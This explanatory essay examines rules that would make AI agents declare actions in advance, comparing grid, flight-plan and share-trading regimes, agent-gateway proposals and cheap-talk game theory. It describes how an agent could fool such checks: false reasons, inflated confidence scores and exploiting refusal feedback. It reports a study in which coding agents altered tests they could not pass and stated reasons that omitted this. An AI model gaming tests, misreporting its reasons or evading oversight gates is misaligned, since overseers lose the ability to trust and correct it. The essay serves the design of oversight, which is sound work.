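# Requiring autonomous agents to declare their intended actions in advance

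## What does it mean to declare an action in advance?

An advance declaration requirement obliges someone to state what they will do before they do it. Pilots file flight plans under such rules, power stations send the grid operator their expected output, and some company directors fix the terms of a share sale months ahead. Recent proposals would extend the idea to AI agents, which are AI-based software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. An agent's declaration could let others coordinate with it, stop it, or hold someone to account for what it does. But people who read a declaration also react to it, which gives the agent, or whoever runs it, a motive to choose the declaration for its effect on them rather than for its accuracy. The main open question about these rules is whether a duty to declare can still work when declarations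 are strategic in this way.

Suppose a delivery company in England runs 8,000 electric vans and has an AI agent buy the power to charge them. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. On 7-kilowatt chargers the vans could draw 56 megawatts at once. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances Britain's grid, and its *Balancing Code No. 1* (2024) covers any unit in the English and Welsh balancing market that can draw 50 megawatts or more (the threshold is lower in Scotland). By 11:00 each day the agent would have to send NESO its "best estimate" of the vans' demand in every half hour of the following day. It could revise each figure until Gate Closure, one hour before the half hour begins, so its figure for the half hour from 18:00, say 40 megawatts, would become final at 17:00. If the agent sent nothing, NESO would carry over the current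 day's figures as its declaration.

NESO is both a recipient of declarations and a coordinator, a body that collects declarations and resolves conflicts between them, as air traffic control does. A rival fleet could receive the same 40-megawatt figure and use it very differently.

### Forecasts, promises, requests and reasons

An agent that "declares its intent" may be predicting what it will do, promising to do it, asking permission to do it, or giving its reason for doing it. Philosophers treat these as different acts that people perform with words, and the encyclopedia entry *Speech Acts* lists requests, promises and predictions among them. The wording often does not show which act is meant. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* uses the sentence "I am going to fail this exam", which is a prediction if the student has not revised and an expression of intention if the student plans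 to hand in a blank page. "The fleet will draw 40 megawatts from six o'clock" is ambiguous in the same way.

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference with a shopper who goes round a shop with a list and a detective who follows, listing what goes into the basket. If list and basket disagree, the detective corrects the list while the shopper corrects the basket, as Thompson (1998) explains in an encyclopedia entry also called *Intention*. Under Britain's grid rules, the fleet agent is like the detective until Gate Closure and should amend its figures whenever its expectations change. Afterwards it is like the shopper. Under NESO's *Balancing Code No. 2* (2024), it can no longer change the figures and must make the vans' demand match them, with exceptions for breakdowns, safety and other unavoidable events. The forecast has become a binding declaration from which the agent may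 not depart without permission or a penalty. Wind farms remain closer to the detective, since their output may still vary with the wind if they prepared the forecast properly.

Each of the four can be false in its own way. Suppose the meters show that the vans drew 25 megawatts instead of the declared 40. Any such difference between the declared action and the action taken is a deviation, whatever its cause. If the vans simply came back late, the forecast was inaccurate but honest. If the agent's own model already predicted 25 when the agent sent 40, the forecast was false, and it would have been just as false if the vans had happened to draw 40. Meter readings can't distinguish an honest forecast from a false one, so a checker has to look at where the figure came from. In its guidance note on these notifications, *FPN Accuracy of BMUs* (2026), NESO expects wind and solar operators who trade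 and notify through one system to use the same models for both.

A promise may be insincere from the start, or sincere and later broken. Perhaps the agent was set to draw 40 megawatts when it made its declaration at 17:00, and cut back when the price jumped an hour later. Its declaration was true when it was made. Promising also presupposes that something in the agent stays fixed. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom an intention is a commitment to a course of action and not merely a desire, so an agent that intends something does not reopen every option at every moment. A charging agent that recomputes its whole schedule whenever prices move arguably has no intentions of this kind. Its declaration about the next hour is a forecast of its own later calculations, even if the rules call it a commitment.

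An agent can mislead others through the scope of its request. It might ask for 56 megawatts when it wants 40, to keep the rest in reserve, or get permission to charge vans and then use the power for something else. An agent that asks for too much need not break any promise, and if nobody asked for its best estimate, it has not misreported one either. But it has still deprived others of capacity they could have used.

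False reasons are the hardest to catch, because they can accompany an accurate declaration of the action. For example, the agent might declare that it is charging at six because the vans leave early, when it is actually doing so to strain the local network, because the company also owns batteries that earn money by relieving the strain. The meters would show exactly the 40 megawatts it declared, so checking them would not expose the false reason.

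A software agent's "reason" for an action can be defined without referring to what goes on in a mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes such a definition from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent caused an outcome intentionally if that outcome was why it chose its policy over an alternative. The test is whether the alternative would suit the agent equally well if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. If the vans were certain to be full by morning and the agent still preferred to charge at six, filling the vans was not its whole reason. Running the test requires rerunning the agent under altered conditions, which the company could perhaps do but the grid operator usually could not.

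A declared reason can mislead without containing a false sentence. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a coding agent that cannot run a shell command without first declaring what type of act it is and why. They gave it programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so that it could pass them only by cheating. Across two open-weight models, 49 of the 400 completed runs involved cheating, and in 44 of these the stated reasons disclosed it, sometimes bluntly. In three of the remaining five, the agent altered a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." That may well have been true, but it left out what the agent was about to do.

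### The six choices behind any requirement

A declaration rule has to specify what the agent declares, to whom, how long before acting, whether the declaration is binding, how it is checked, and what happens if the agent deviates from it.

Much depends on the details of the rule. The fleet agent could declare one total or a figure for every depot. Separate figures would help an engineer worried about one overloaded cable, but would also show a competitor where the vans are. A longer lead time, the interval between the declaration and the action, gives recipients more time to react but makes the forecast less reliable, so some rules set both a minimum and a maximum. In Latvia, LGS's *ENR 1.10 FLIGHT PLANNING* (2026) sets a minimum of three hours for flights that may face traffic flow restrictions and a maximum of 120 hours for all flights. A rule also needs a tolerance, the amount of deviation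 it accepts before anyone asks questions or imposes a penalty.

The table compares three existing regimes on the six choices. For flight plans, it follows three rules published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA): *SERA.4005 Contents of a flight plan*, *SERA.4001 Submission of a flight plan* and *SERA.8020 Adherence to flight plan*. For power stations, it follows NESO's codes and guidance. For share sales, it follows the American rule in the eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*. Under this rule, people accused of insider trading can defend themselves by showing that they planned the trade before they learned the inside information. Equiniti's *Rule 10b5-1 Amendments* summarises who learns of such a plan.

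| Choice | Flight plan (UK) | Power station schedule (Britain) | Pre-arranged share sale (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is declared | Route, level, speed, timing, people on board | Expected output in each half hour | Amount, price and date, or a formula for them |
| To whom | Air traffic services | Grid operator | Usually a broker; the company reports that the plan exists |
| How long before | At least 60 minutes before departure | By 11:00 the day before, revisable until one hour ahead | 90 to 120 days for directors and officers, 30 for other insiders |
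| Does it bind? | Yes for controlled flights, except for cleared changes and emergencies | After Gate Closure, except for unavoidable events | The seller may depart from it but loses the defence |
| How checked | Pilots' reports and, on some flights, an automatic data link | Monthly comparison with metered output (wind since March 2025, most other units from January 2027) | The seller must prove that the trade followed the plan |
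| What follows a deviation | Regain the track; report speed changes of 5% and time errors above 2 minutes | Talks with the operator, then possible referral to the regulator | No defence for that trade; a changed plan counts as a new one, with a new wait |

Changing the answer to one of these questions can produce quite a different rule. South Korea also makes company insiders plan large share trades ahead, but they must declare their plans to the public. Under the Financial Services Commission's *Insider Transactions of Listed Companies Subject to the Prior Disclosure Requirement* (2024), they must disclose the expected price, volume and trading period at least 30 days beforehand, and the amount they trade may differ from the plan by up to 30%. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, they must also disclose the purpose of the trade. None of the regimes in the table requires a reason for the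 declared action.

### What the declaration is for

The kind of declaration worth demanding depends on its purpose, and there are three main candidates: coordination, a chance to refuse, and accountability afterwards.

A good forecast is often enough for coordination. NESO uses notifications to work out which units will be running so that it can keep the system secure, and it can do this without knowing why the vans are charging. A promise becomes useful once others stand to lose if the figure is wrong. NESO pays units to move up or down from their declared levels and would pay the wrong amounts if those levels were fictional, which helps to explain why the forecast becomes an obligation at Gate Closure. Flight plans also serve coordination in a looser sense, since rescuers use them to look for missing aircraft and military units use them to avoid intercepting a flight just to identify it.

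If a declaration is meant to give someone a chance to refuse an action, it must be a request, and something must hold the action back until the answer comes. If the lead time is too short for anyone to refuse, the request is in practice only a forecast. Aviation has both the request and the hold. The CAA's *GM1 SERA.4001 Submission of a flight plan* distinguishes a submitted plan from a "filed" one, which air traffic services have received and accepted. In Albania, Albcontrol's *ENR 1.10 Flight planning* (2026) forbids a flight to operate until the European flight plan processing system has acknowledged its plan. The software equivalent is an execution gate, a component that carries out only actions that the agent declared and someone approved. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) argues that an action proposed by an AI system does not yet carry the authority to change anything outside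 the system, and that the conditions governing it may shift before execution, so an approval from ten minutes ago may be out of date.

Accountability requires a record that the agent cannot rewrite and that contains something the agent could violate. A promise works well, as does a reason specific enough to test. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) acknowledges that the concept of accountability is unsettled, but envisages agents that account for their conduct and demand that others do the same. Forecasts are a weaker basis because an honest forecast can be wrong, unless the rules separately require honesty or care in forecasting, as British energy law does. Ofgem's *Open letter on dynamic parameters and other information submitted by generators* (2021) recalls the regulator's finding that the generating company InterGen had submitted false and misleading information in 2016, including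 its best estimate of expected generation.

These purposes conflict over revisions. A coordinator wants the fleet agent to correct its declared 40 megawatts as soon as a charger fails, whereas an investigator wants the original figure to stay unchanged. As a compromise, the grid code allows free revision up to a deadline and none after it. The American share rule is much stricter. It treats any change to amount, price or timing as ending the old plan, because someone who could adjust a plan freely could trade on whatever they had learned since making it.

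### How declarations differ from logs and permissions

A log records what an agent did. *Right to History* (2026) argues for keeping a tamper-proof one because people need to know what happened, prove it to third parties, and verify that the agent stayed within its authorised bounds. But a log comes too late for anyone to coordinate with the action or refuse it, and it may not show the action's purpose. Bobadilla and colleagues give the example of a command that disables one line of a test file. The same command might be a harmless experiment or a way to switch off a check that the agent could not satisfy. With a prior declaration next to the log, a reviewer can at least compare what the agent claimed with what it did, so Bobadilla and colleagues store the two together, outside the agent's reach.

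Knowing what an agent is permitted to do is not enough to know what it will do. The delivery company might authorise its agent to buy up to 56 megawatts, but NESO still wouldn't know what the agent planned to do at six o'clock. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, makes the same point about access tokens, the digital credentials that let software use a service. They show what an agent is permitted to do, but no existing standard covers what it believes it is doing or why. Williams (2026), in *Intent Token*, another draft internet standard, uses "declared intent" differently, to mean the action that the principal authorises before the agent carries it out. That is a permission from the principal, whereas Sato's declaration comes from the agent.

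*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) separates four questions about any consequential act: who delegated it (permission), which step changed something (action), what evidence connects the permission to the action (trace), and where someone could have paused it (checkpoint). There can be good answers to the first three even when the declaration was false. The fleet agent could declare 40 megawatts and then draw 55, within its authority and with the full draw logged, and NESO would have balanced the grid for the wrong amount.

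## What has been proposed for AI agents?

The main technical proposals put a check between an AI agent and whatever it would change, but they differ in who declares what. Sato's Intent Declaration Primitive would require the agent to declare each action and its reasons. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that the agent name an action and then collect evidence from others that the conditions for it are met. In payment schemes such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a person signs limits in advance and the agent must stay within them.

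### Declaring every step

Under Sato's draft, an agent would submit a declaration with every action that changes something, such as approving a payment or altering a record. The declaration goes to an execution gate in the same software call as the request to act, and the gate rejects any request without one. The table shows the main fields as the delivery company's charging agent might fill them in.

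| Field | What the agent supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action | The exact name of the action | StartCharging |
| Declared goal | Up to 500 characters | "Have all vans full by 05:00" |
| Reasoning basis | One of six types, with an explanation of up to 1,000 characters | Inference: "Early departures leave too little time later in the night" |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 for how sure the agent is that the action is appropriate | 0.85 |
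| Need for a human decision | None, recommended or required | None |
| Earlier events | References to log entries, including earlier refusals of the same action | Empty, as this is a first attempt |

The six types of reasoning basis are applying a rule, inferring the action from context, following an instruction, gathering information, moving a larger mission to its next stage, and retrying after a refusal.

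The gate first checks that the declaration is complete and matches the agent's credential. Before deciding whether to allow the action, it signs the declaration and adds it to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A refused request therefore leaves as permanent a record as a successful one, and the agent can't make up a reason after learning the outcome.

Whether the policy allows an action can depend on the reasons the agent declares. One of Sato's sample rules permits a payment only if the agent declares that it is following an instruction. Another permits the agent to close a booking only if it declares a confidence of at least 0.8. The agent can also declare that it requires a human decision, and the gate then holds the action back even if the policy would have allowed it.

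Sato works through the example of a payment. The agent first requests it based on its own inference, and the policy rejects the request. The agent tries again, explaining that the amount exceeds what it may pay alone and asking for a human decision. Once a person approves, the agent submits a third declaration based on that person's instruction, and the gate makes the payment. The log then holds nine entries, so a reviewer can see who allowed the payment and that the agent first tried to make it alone.

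The draft acknowledges that a declaration is not proof, since a compromised agent may misreport its reasoning. For example, the payment rule requires an agent that claims to be following an instruction to identify the mandate or session it came from, but none of the draft's validation steps require the gate to check that anyone gave the instruction. A false claim could get the payment through and be discovered only in a later audit, if at all.

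Agents with limited reasoning ability may use a shorter form that leaves out the goal and the reasons. The gate then records the reasoning as "UNSPECIFIED" and, in the version of 10 June 2026, enters a confidence of 0.5 for the agent. The rules for a particular kind of record or transaction can exclude the short form. Where they don't, an operator who wants to disclose little can easily do so by using it.

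The declaration arrives with the request, so there is almost no lead time. Software can still refuse the action, and the declaration leaves a record for accountability, but it does little to help others coordinate. NESO, for example, could not plan around a charging session that it learned of only as the session began. Sato's version of 30 June adds an earlier declaration, in which the agent submits the outcome it expects from a whole session and possibly a fallback. The gate checks that these outcomes exist and fall within the agent's mandate. This gives more notice, but only to the gate and whoever can read its log.

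### Refusals that coach the agent

When the policy refuses an action, the gate sends back a reason, the actions the agent can currently take and the number of times it has already refused the same request. Sato intends this partly to save computing power, since an agent that learns nothing from a refusal is likely to try the same thing again. An agent that retries must explain what has changed since its last attempt, and the operator can set the gate to call in a human after, say, three refusals.

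The version of 30 June also requires refusals to list the parts of the declaration that, if different, would have led to approval. In Sato's example, the agent learns that it needs a confidence level of 0.75 or above. An honest agent might gather more information until it is that confident, but a dishonest one can simply write 0.75. The example is also hard to reconcile with the same document's rule that implementers must not reveal policy thresholds.

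Sato expects some agents to inflate their confidence, and the draft includes a test for it. Over a window of at least ten declarations, the gate counts the refusals and the cases that went to a human. It divides that count by the number of declarations with a confidence of 0.8 or more, and issues a warning if the result exceeds 0.4.

This test compares declared confidence with the gate's own decisions, not with how the actions turned out, so it can miss inflated confidence. Suppose the policy requires 0.8 for closing a booking and an agent always declares 0.95, whatever its real estimate. If there are no other grounds for refusal, the gate approves all ten requests, the ratio is zero and the agent gets no warning. An honest agent that declares 0.85 ten times and is refused five times on unrelated grounds has a ratio of 0.5 and does get a warning. The draft limits the damage by forbidding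 implementers to grant elevated privileges on declared confidence alone. It recommends that policies also consider earlier refusals, any active warning of this kind and a separate trust score based on the agent's record. The agent that always declares 0.95 would have no refusals or warnings, so only the trust score could count against it.

### Comparing the action with the declaration

After each action, the gate compares the name of the declared action with the name of the action it carried out. In Sato's version of 10 June, a difference of even one character is a critical finding, and the agent's session stops until a human has dealt with the finding. The version of 30 June requires only a warning. It also introduces partial matches, where both names belong to the same family but one is more specific, as when an agent declares booking actions in general and then cancels a booking. Sato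 recognises that an agent could hide real mismatches among many partial matches. The gate must therefore reject declarations that use such catch-all names, and raise an alert if partial matches become frequent.

Comparing actions only by name is very coarse. If the charging agent declares 40 megawatts in its stated goal and then draws 55, the gate records a match because the action is "StartCharging" either way. A payment of ten times the amount mentioned in the goal would also match. The comparison leaves out the stated goal and reasons, even though they distinguish this proposal from an ordinary permission system.

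It is also unclear how often a lying agent would produce a mismatch, because the gate carries out the action named in the request. Sato lists three causes of a mismatch: a programming error, an agent coerced or compromised after its declaration, and an agent that exploited the short gap between declaring and acting. These are worth catching, though a human has to work out which one occurred. But an agent that gives a false reason for an accurately named action would pass the gate.

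How far others can trust the log depends on where the gate runs, and the draft defines three levels of conformance:

- At Level 1, the gate is a code library inside the agent's own environment, and the application may manage the key that signs the log. Sato calls the resulting protection against suppressed entries "probabilistic" and recommends lodging records with an outside transparency service.
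- At Level 2, the gate is a separate process, and the agent has no access to the signing key. Someone who wanted to suppress an entry would have to break into the gate as well.
- At Level 3, the gate runs in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, and the key works only there.

Moving up a level makes the record harder to tamper with but does not make its declarations more accurate, so a Level 3 gate would preserve a false reason unaltered.

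All this remains one person's proposal. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, a working document, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it. Sato, who works for the Japanese company MyAuberge, marks the draft as intended for the standards track, which is an aim rather than a status. The IETF's page for the companion draft on calling in a human, *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream. The current version of the Intent Declaration Primitive is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December 2026. Another companion draft, from September 2026, reports that MyAuberge has run a reference implementation for travel bookings since early 2026. Sato presents this implementation as a model of the records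 that agents act on, so it is not evidence that the declarations themselves are honest or useful.

### Evidence instead of reasons

Salfeld-Nebgen proposes dealing with AI agents the way institutions deal with powerful people. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, a doctor needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source, but nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts. Similarly, AI agents could plan however they like but would have no power of their own to carry out designated high-risk actions.

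The agent declares to a central hub which action it wants to take, and the hub returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the evidence required. The agent then visits the services that can supply the evidence. Each service checks one condition and uses its own key to sign its answer, the identifier and an expiry time. The agent carries the signed answers back to the hub, which applies a fixed policy and refuses by default. If the policy is satisfied, the hub either performs the action itself or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. The hub records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

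Salfeld-Nebgen's main example is an agent that has written a new software feature and wants to deploy it to live users. The agent needs evidence from three services: the one that runs automated tests, the one that tracks code reviews and a security scanner. In the example, the testing service reports that all tests passed and that they exercised 94.2% of the code. Before it considers whether this is good enough, the hub checks that every signature is valid, that every answer carries the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing. The policy then requires:

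- passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code;
- at least two approvals from reviewers, with no comments left unresolved;
- no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

The agent can't forge any of this because it doesn't hold the services' keys, and it can't reuse last week's test results because they carry a different identifier. This makes the declaration much harder to manipulate than a confidence score. If the agent declares a deployment when the tests have failed, the hub will block it however the declaration is worded.

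The testing service's sample answer contains the request's identifier and the test results, but does not show which version of the code the service tested. Unless the hub or the service establishes this in some other way, an agent could have a sound version tested and deploy another, so an implementer would need to close this gap. Tying evidence to a declaration is useful only if the declaration is specific enough. "StartCharging" has the same weakness, since it covers both 40 and 55 megawatts.

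The paper itself identifies other limits. The hub can verify that a service signed an answer but not that the answer is true, so one compromised service or stolen key undermines every condition it covers. A fact may change between the check and the action, and a short expiry time only reduces this risk. Someone must also decide which actions are risky enough to need the procedure, and collecting several signatures takes too long for routine, high-volume operations. The procedure would not suit an agent that adjusts the charging of 8,000 vans every few minutes.

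The hub can't tell whether an agent's declared purpose is its real one, which is the most important limit here. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that an agent could request a properly governed action for the wrong reason, or break a harmful goal into steps that each look legitimate. Human institutions have the same problem. For example, a doctor can follow every procedure while prescribing a drug for an illegitimate purpose. As a remedy, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests that people review novel or unusual patterns, which depends on someone noticing them.

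Sato's gate therefore collects reasons with little to check them against, while Salfeld-Nebgen's hub collects checkable facts but not reasons. Salfeld-Nebgen's courier model seems clearly stronger for actions whose safety depends on verifiable conditions, but it is less useful when the danger lies in what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Limits signed by a person

With a mandate, the user, rather than the agent, declares in advance what the agent may do. Verifiable Intent is a format that authorises agents to act for people through cryptographically signed constraints, according to Headless Oracle (2026), which helped to draft an extension to it. For example, a customer might sign a mandate to buy running shoes for up to £120 this week. When the agent tries to buy a pair for £95, the merchant can check the purchase against the mandate before accepting it.

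The agent can't rewrite the limits without invalidating the signature, so the merchant doesn't have to trust what the agent claims about them. The check is also possible at the moment of sale, because the price, product and mandate are all available by then. By contrast, if a declaration says the vans will draw 40 megawatts at six o'clock, nobody can check it until then.

However, a mandate reveals little about what the agent will do. The merchant learns that the customer would pay up to £120, and might well exploit that, but doesn't learn whether the agent will buy anything. Like any other permission, a mandate can't replace a declaration if the purpose is coordination.

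Mandates also differ in how much discretion they give the agent. Williams is concerned that an agent may interpret its authority in ways the principal did not intend, and so ties each token to a specific action and session and gives it a time limit. This prevents creative interpretations, but the principal has to know in advance which actions will be necessary. A broad mandate spares the principal this work but gives the agent more freedom to act in ways the principal did not expect.

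Delegation between agents raises further problems. *Intent Provenance Protocol* (2026), another Internet-Draft, has a rule that authority can only narrow as it passes down the chain. If the charging agent hands one depot to a second agent with a limit of 7 megawatts, the second agent can't authorise a third to buy 10. For long-running tasks, Vandoulas (2026), in *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)*, adds points where a human must approve before the agent continues.

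Sato points out that mandates and declarations can work together. An auditor with both could see what the principal allowed and what the agent claimed to be doing at each step.

### Declaring a policy instead of an action

An agent that acts thousands of times a day might do better to declare the rule it will follow than to declare each action. The charging agent could publicly commit to charging only when power costs less than £80 per megawatt-hour, and to never drawing more than 56 megawatts. Anyone who knew the price could then work out roughly what the agent would do, and it would not need to send a new declaration every time the price changed. Similarly, the American rule on pre-arranged share sales already lets a seller set a formula instead of an amount, price and date.

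Some technical proposals contain parts of this idea. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub publishes, in machine-readable form, the evidence that each governed action requires. An agent can therefore find out in advance what it will need, and others can find out which checks it will have to undergo. However, the hub publishes conditions it imposes, not a plan the agent has chosen.

Sato's companion draft of September 2026 comes closer with its "standing plans", which cover a whole operation. In its example, a response to an imagined earthquake in Hokkaido, the plan limits the agents to that prefecture, four kinds of record and one month, and restricts how far they can delegate. The prefecture's governor approves the plan, an authorised agent activates it, and every later request by an agent has to refer to it. But the plan isn't meant for the public. Sato wants its geographical limits treated as sensitive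 because they reveal where an operator's agents may act.

Policies are harder to check than single actions. One evening's charging is consistent with many rules, including rules with an exception that has not yet come up. A checker would need either a long record of the agent's behaviour or access to its software, with some assurance that the agent really runs on that software. A strict limit, such as the 56 megawatts, is much easier to check because a single reading above it proves a violation.

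### What supervisors and laws require

Financial supervisors have so far focused on the institutions that use AI rather than on the individual actions of their agents. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, published a consultation report titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It proposed 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions, including board oversight, clear responsibilities, risk assessment of each use, testing and monitoring, and human oversight that takes account of a system's autonomy. As the report summarises them, none of the 12 requires an agent to declare its actions in advance.

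The practices are not binding either. The Financial Stability Board calls them a "menu" and says it does not intend to set an international standard. The law firm Skadden still expects them to influence how supervisors work (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). In its response to the consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry group, argued that the practices and case studies should not become prescriptive requirements. The final report followed in October, again with 12 practices (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026).

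Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations set checkpoints where a person must approve sensitive actions, such as irreversible ones. This is closer to an advance declaration, because a person can't approve an action without first learning what it is. But the organisation chooses the checkpoints, and the request goes to its own staff, not to the counterparties or coordinators the action might affect.

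No law in force appears to require AI agents in general to declare individual actions before taking them. Sato presents the Intent Declaration Primitive as a way to satisfy Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically so that people can monitor and review them. A company could do this by recording each action as it happens, without the agent stating an intention. Sato's draft might make such logs more informative, but it goes well beyond what the article requires.

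Agents can still be subject to declaration duties that apply to a particular activity. The delivery company would have to give NESO its forecasts whether an AI agent, a simpler program or an employee prepared them.

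## When is a declaration worth believing?

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, it binds nobody, and the recipient can't check it at the time. The fleet agent's 40 megawatts would be cheap talk if the company never suffered for getting the figure wrong. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still be useful, contrary to the common view. The recipient's response does affect payoffs, so a sender whose interests largely match the recipient's would hurt itself by lying. How far anyone should believe a declaration depends on what the sender gains from being believed, and on whether penalties or other devices can remove that gain.

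### How conflicting interests blur a message

Suppose the local network company reserves cable capacity for the vans each evening. It wants to reserve exactly what they will draw, since other customers could use the rest. The agent knows how much the vans will draw, but to the company, every amount from 0 to 56 megawatts is equally likely. The agent would like the company to reserve 7 megawatts more than the vans need.

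Exact figures can't work here, because the agent would add 7 if the network company believed them and 14 if the company learned to subtract 7. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that vaguer messages can work. In every equilibrium of its model, meaning a situation in which neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the true value lies in. Farrell and Rabin explain that this can be stable because, with so few messages to choose from, the only exaggerations available may be too large to be tempting.

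Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works out the intervals for the case where each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. A sender exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. If the boundaries are x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the sender's bias is b, this gives

xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ + 4b

so each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 7 megawatts, that is 28 megawatts, and the range has room for only two intervals, 0–14 and 14–56. The network company reserves the midpoint, 7 or 35. An agent that needs 14 would like 21, which is equally far from both. An agent that needs less prefers the lower message, and one that needs more prefers the higher.

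| Margin the agent wants | The most it can credibly convey |
|---|---|
| 2 MW | Whether demand is 0–2, 2–12, 12–30 or 30–56 MW |
| 7 MW | Whether demand is above or below 14 MW |
| 14 MW or more | Nothing |

A rule that demands figures to the nearest megawatt would not make these messages more informative, because the agent would supply a precise number and a sensible recipient would still read it as "more than 14". This also hurts the agent's principal, the delivery company. Under Wolitzky's assumptions, both sides do better on average when messages are more informative, so the company would gain if it could commit to honesty before it knew the evening's demand.

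Asking a different question can make cheap talk more informative. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods wants to sell one of them and doesn't care which. Nobody should believe the seller's praise of either good, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an agent that exaggerates its total demand might still be honest about which of two depots needs more power, as long as it doesn't favour one of them. Another option is to ask two parties separately and respond to any disagreement in a way that both dislike. This works only if both know the truth, they don't coordinate their answers, and such a response exists.

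### Announcing what one will do

An agent that announces an action can still change its mind, unlike the agent above, which was reporting a fact it couldn't change. Whether the listener believes the announcement may also affect what the agent then wants to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to announcements. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

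In their simplest example, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2" and Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him to Eatery 2. Her announcement passes both tests, so Roberto can rely on it even though nothing binds her to it.

A promise to work hard on a joint project may not be worth believing. Suppose Susan and Roberto get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack, while a lone slacker gets 8 and leaves the other with 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by slacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both worked. Susan would like Roberto to believe that she will work hard even if she won't, and his belief gives her no reason to do it.

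In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann describes a case in between. Two agents each choose between cooperating and playing safe. The table lists the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| First plays safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose the first agent announces that it will cooperate. If the second believes this, it will cooperate as well. The announcement is self-committing because the first agent then gets 9 by keeping its word and only 8 by breaking it.

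But the first agent may doubt that the second will believe it. If it thinks the second will cooperate with probability p, it expects 9p from cooperating and 8p + 7(1 − p) from playing safe. Cooperating is better only if p is above 7/8, so even an agent that is 80% sure that its partner will cooperate will play safe. It still announces cooperation, because it gets 8 instead of 7 if its partner cooperates. Agents therefore make the same announcement whether or not they will cooperate, and Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

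A penalty for announcing cooperation and then playing safe can separate them. If the expected penalty is F, an agent that means to play safe gets at most 8 − F by announcing cooperation and at least 7 by telling the truth. An expected penalty above 1 therefore removes the gain from lying. It also makes agents more likely to cooperate after announcing it, since p now only has to exceed (7 − F)/8, which is less than 3/4.

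Farrell and Rabin suspected that people would manage quite well in this game without any penalty. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested this on students in Barcelona, who played three versions of the game for ten rounds with changing partners. One version used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Pairs reached mutual cooperation 16% of the time when nobody could communicate, and 86% of the time when one player first sent a written note about their intended move. Senders who announced cooperation followed through 94% of the time.

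The result depended on whether senders wrote the note before or after choosing their move. In other sessions they had to choose first, and everyone knew this. Mutual cooperation fell to 38%, and only 57% of the senders who announced cooperation had chosen it. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which senders promised cooperation 71 times and kept the promise 7 times. So people are more honest than Aumann's argument implies, but not when lying clearly benefits them. These experiments don't show whether AI agents behave similarly, but software that settles its plan and then writes a declaration looks more like the senders who chose first.

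### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a false declaration earns the principal a gain G, someone detects and proves it with probability q, and the sanction is then S. Misleading others yields G − qS on average, so it doesn't pay if

q × S ≥ G.

If the delivery company could make £2,000 from one false figure and the regulator catches one in twenty, the sanction has to be at least £40,000. If better metering raises the detection rate to one in four, £8,000 is enough.

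Very small fines do little to make a declaration believable. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that as the cost of misreporting becomes small, his model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk, where lying costs nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the opposite extreme, models in which senders may withhold information but can't lie because it is verifiable. The signed test results in Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal are close to this extreme, but a forecast of tonight's demand is not.

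The condition also assumes that only liars pay. A meter shows a deviation but not its cause, so a rule that punishes every large deviation will punish some honest agents as well. If it penalises an honest declaration with probability f, honesty costs fS on average and the condition becomes

(q − f) × S ≥ G.

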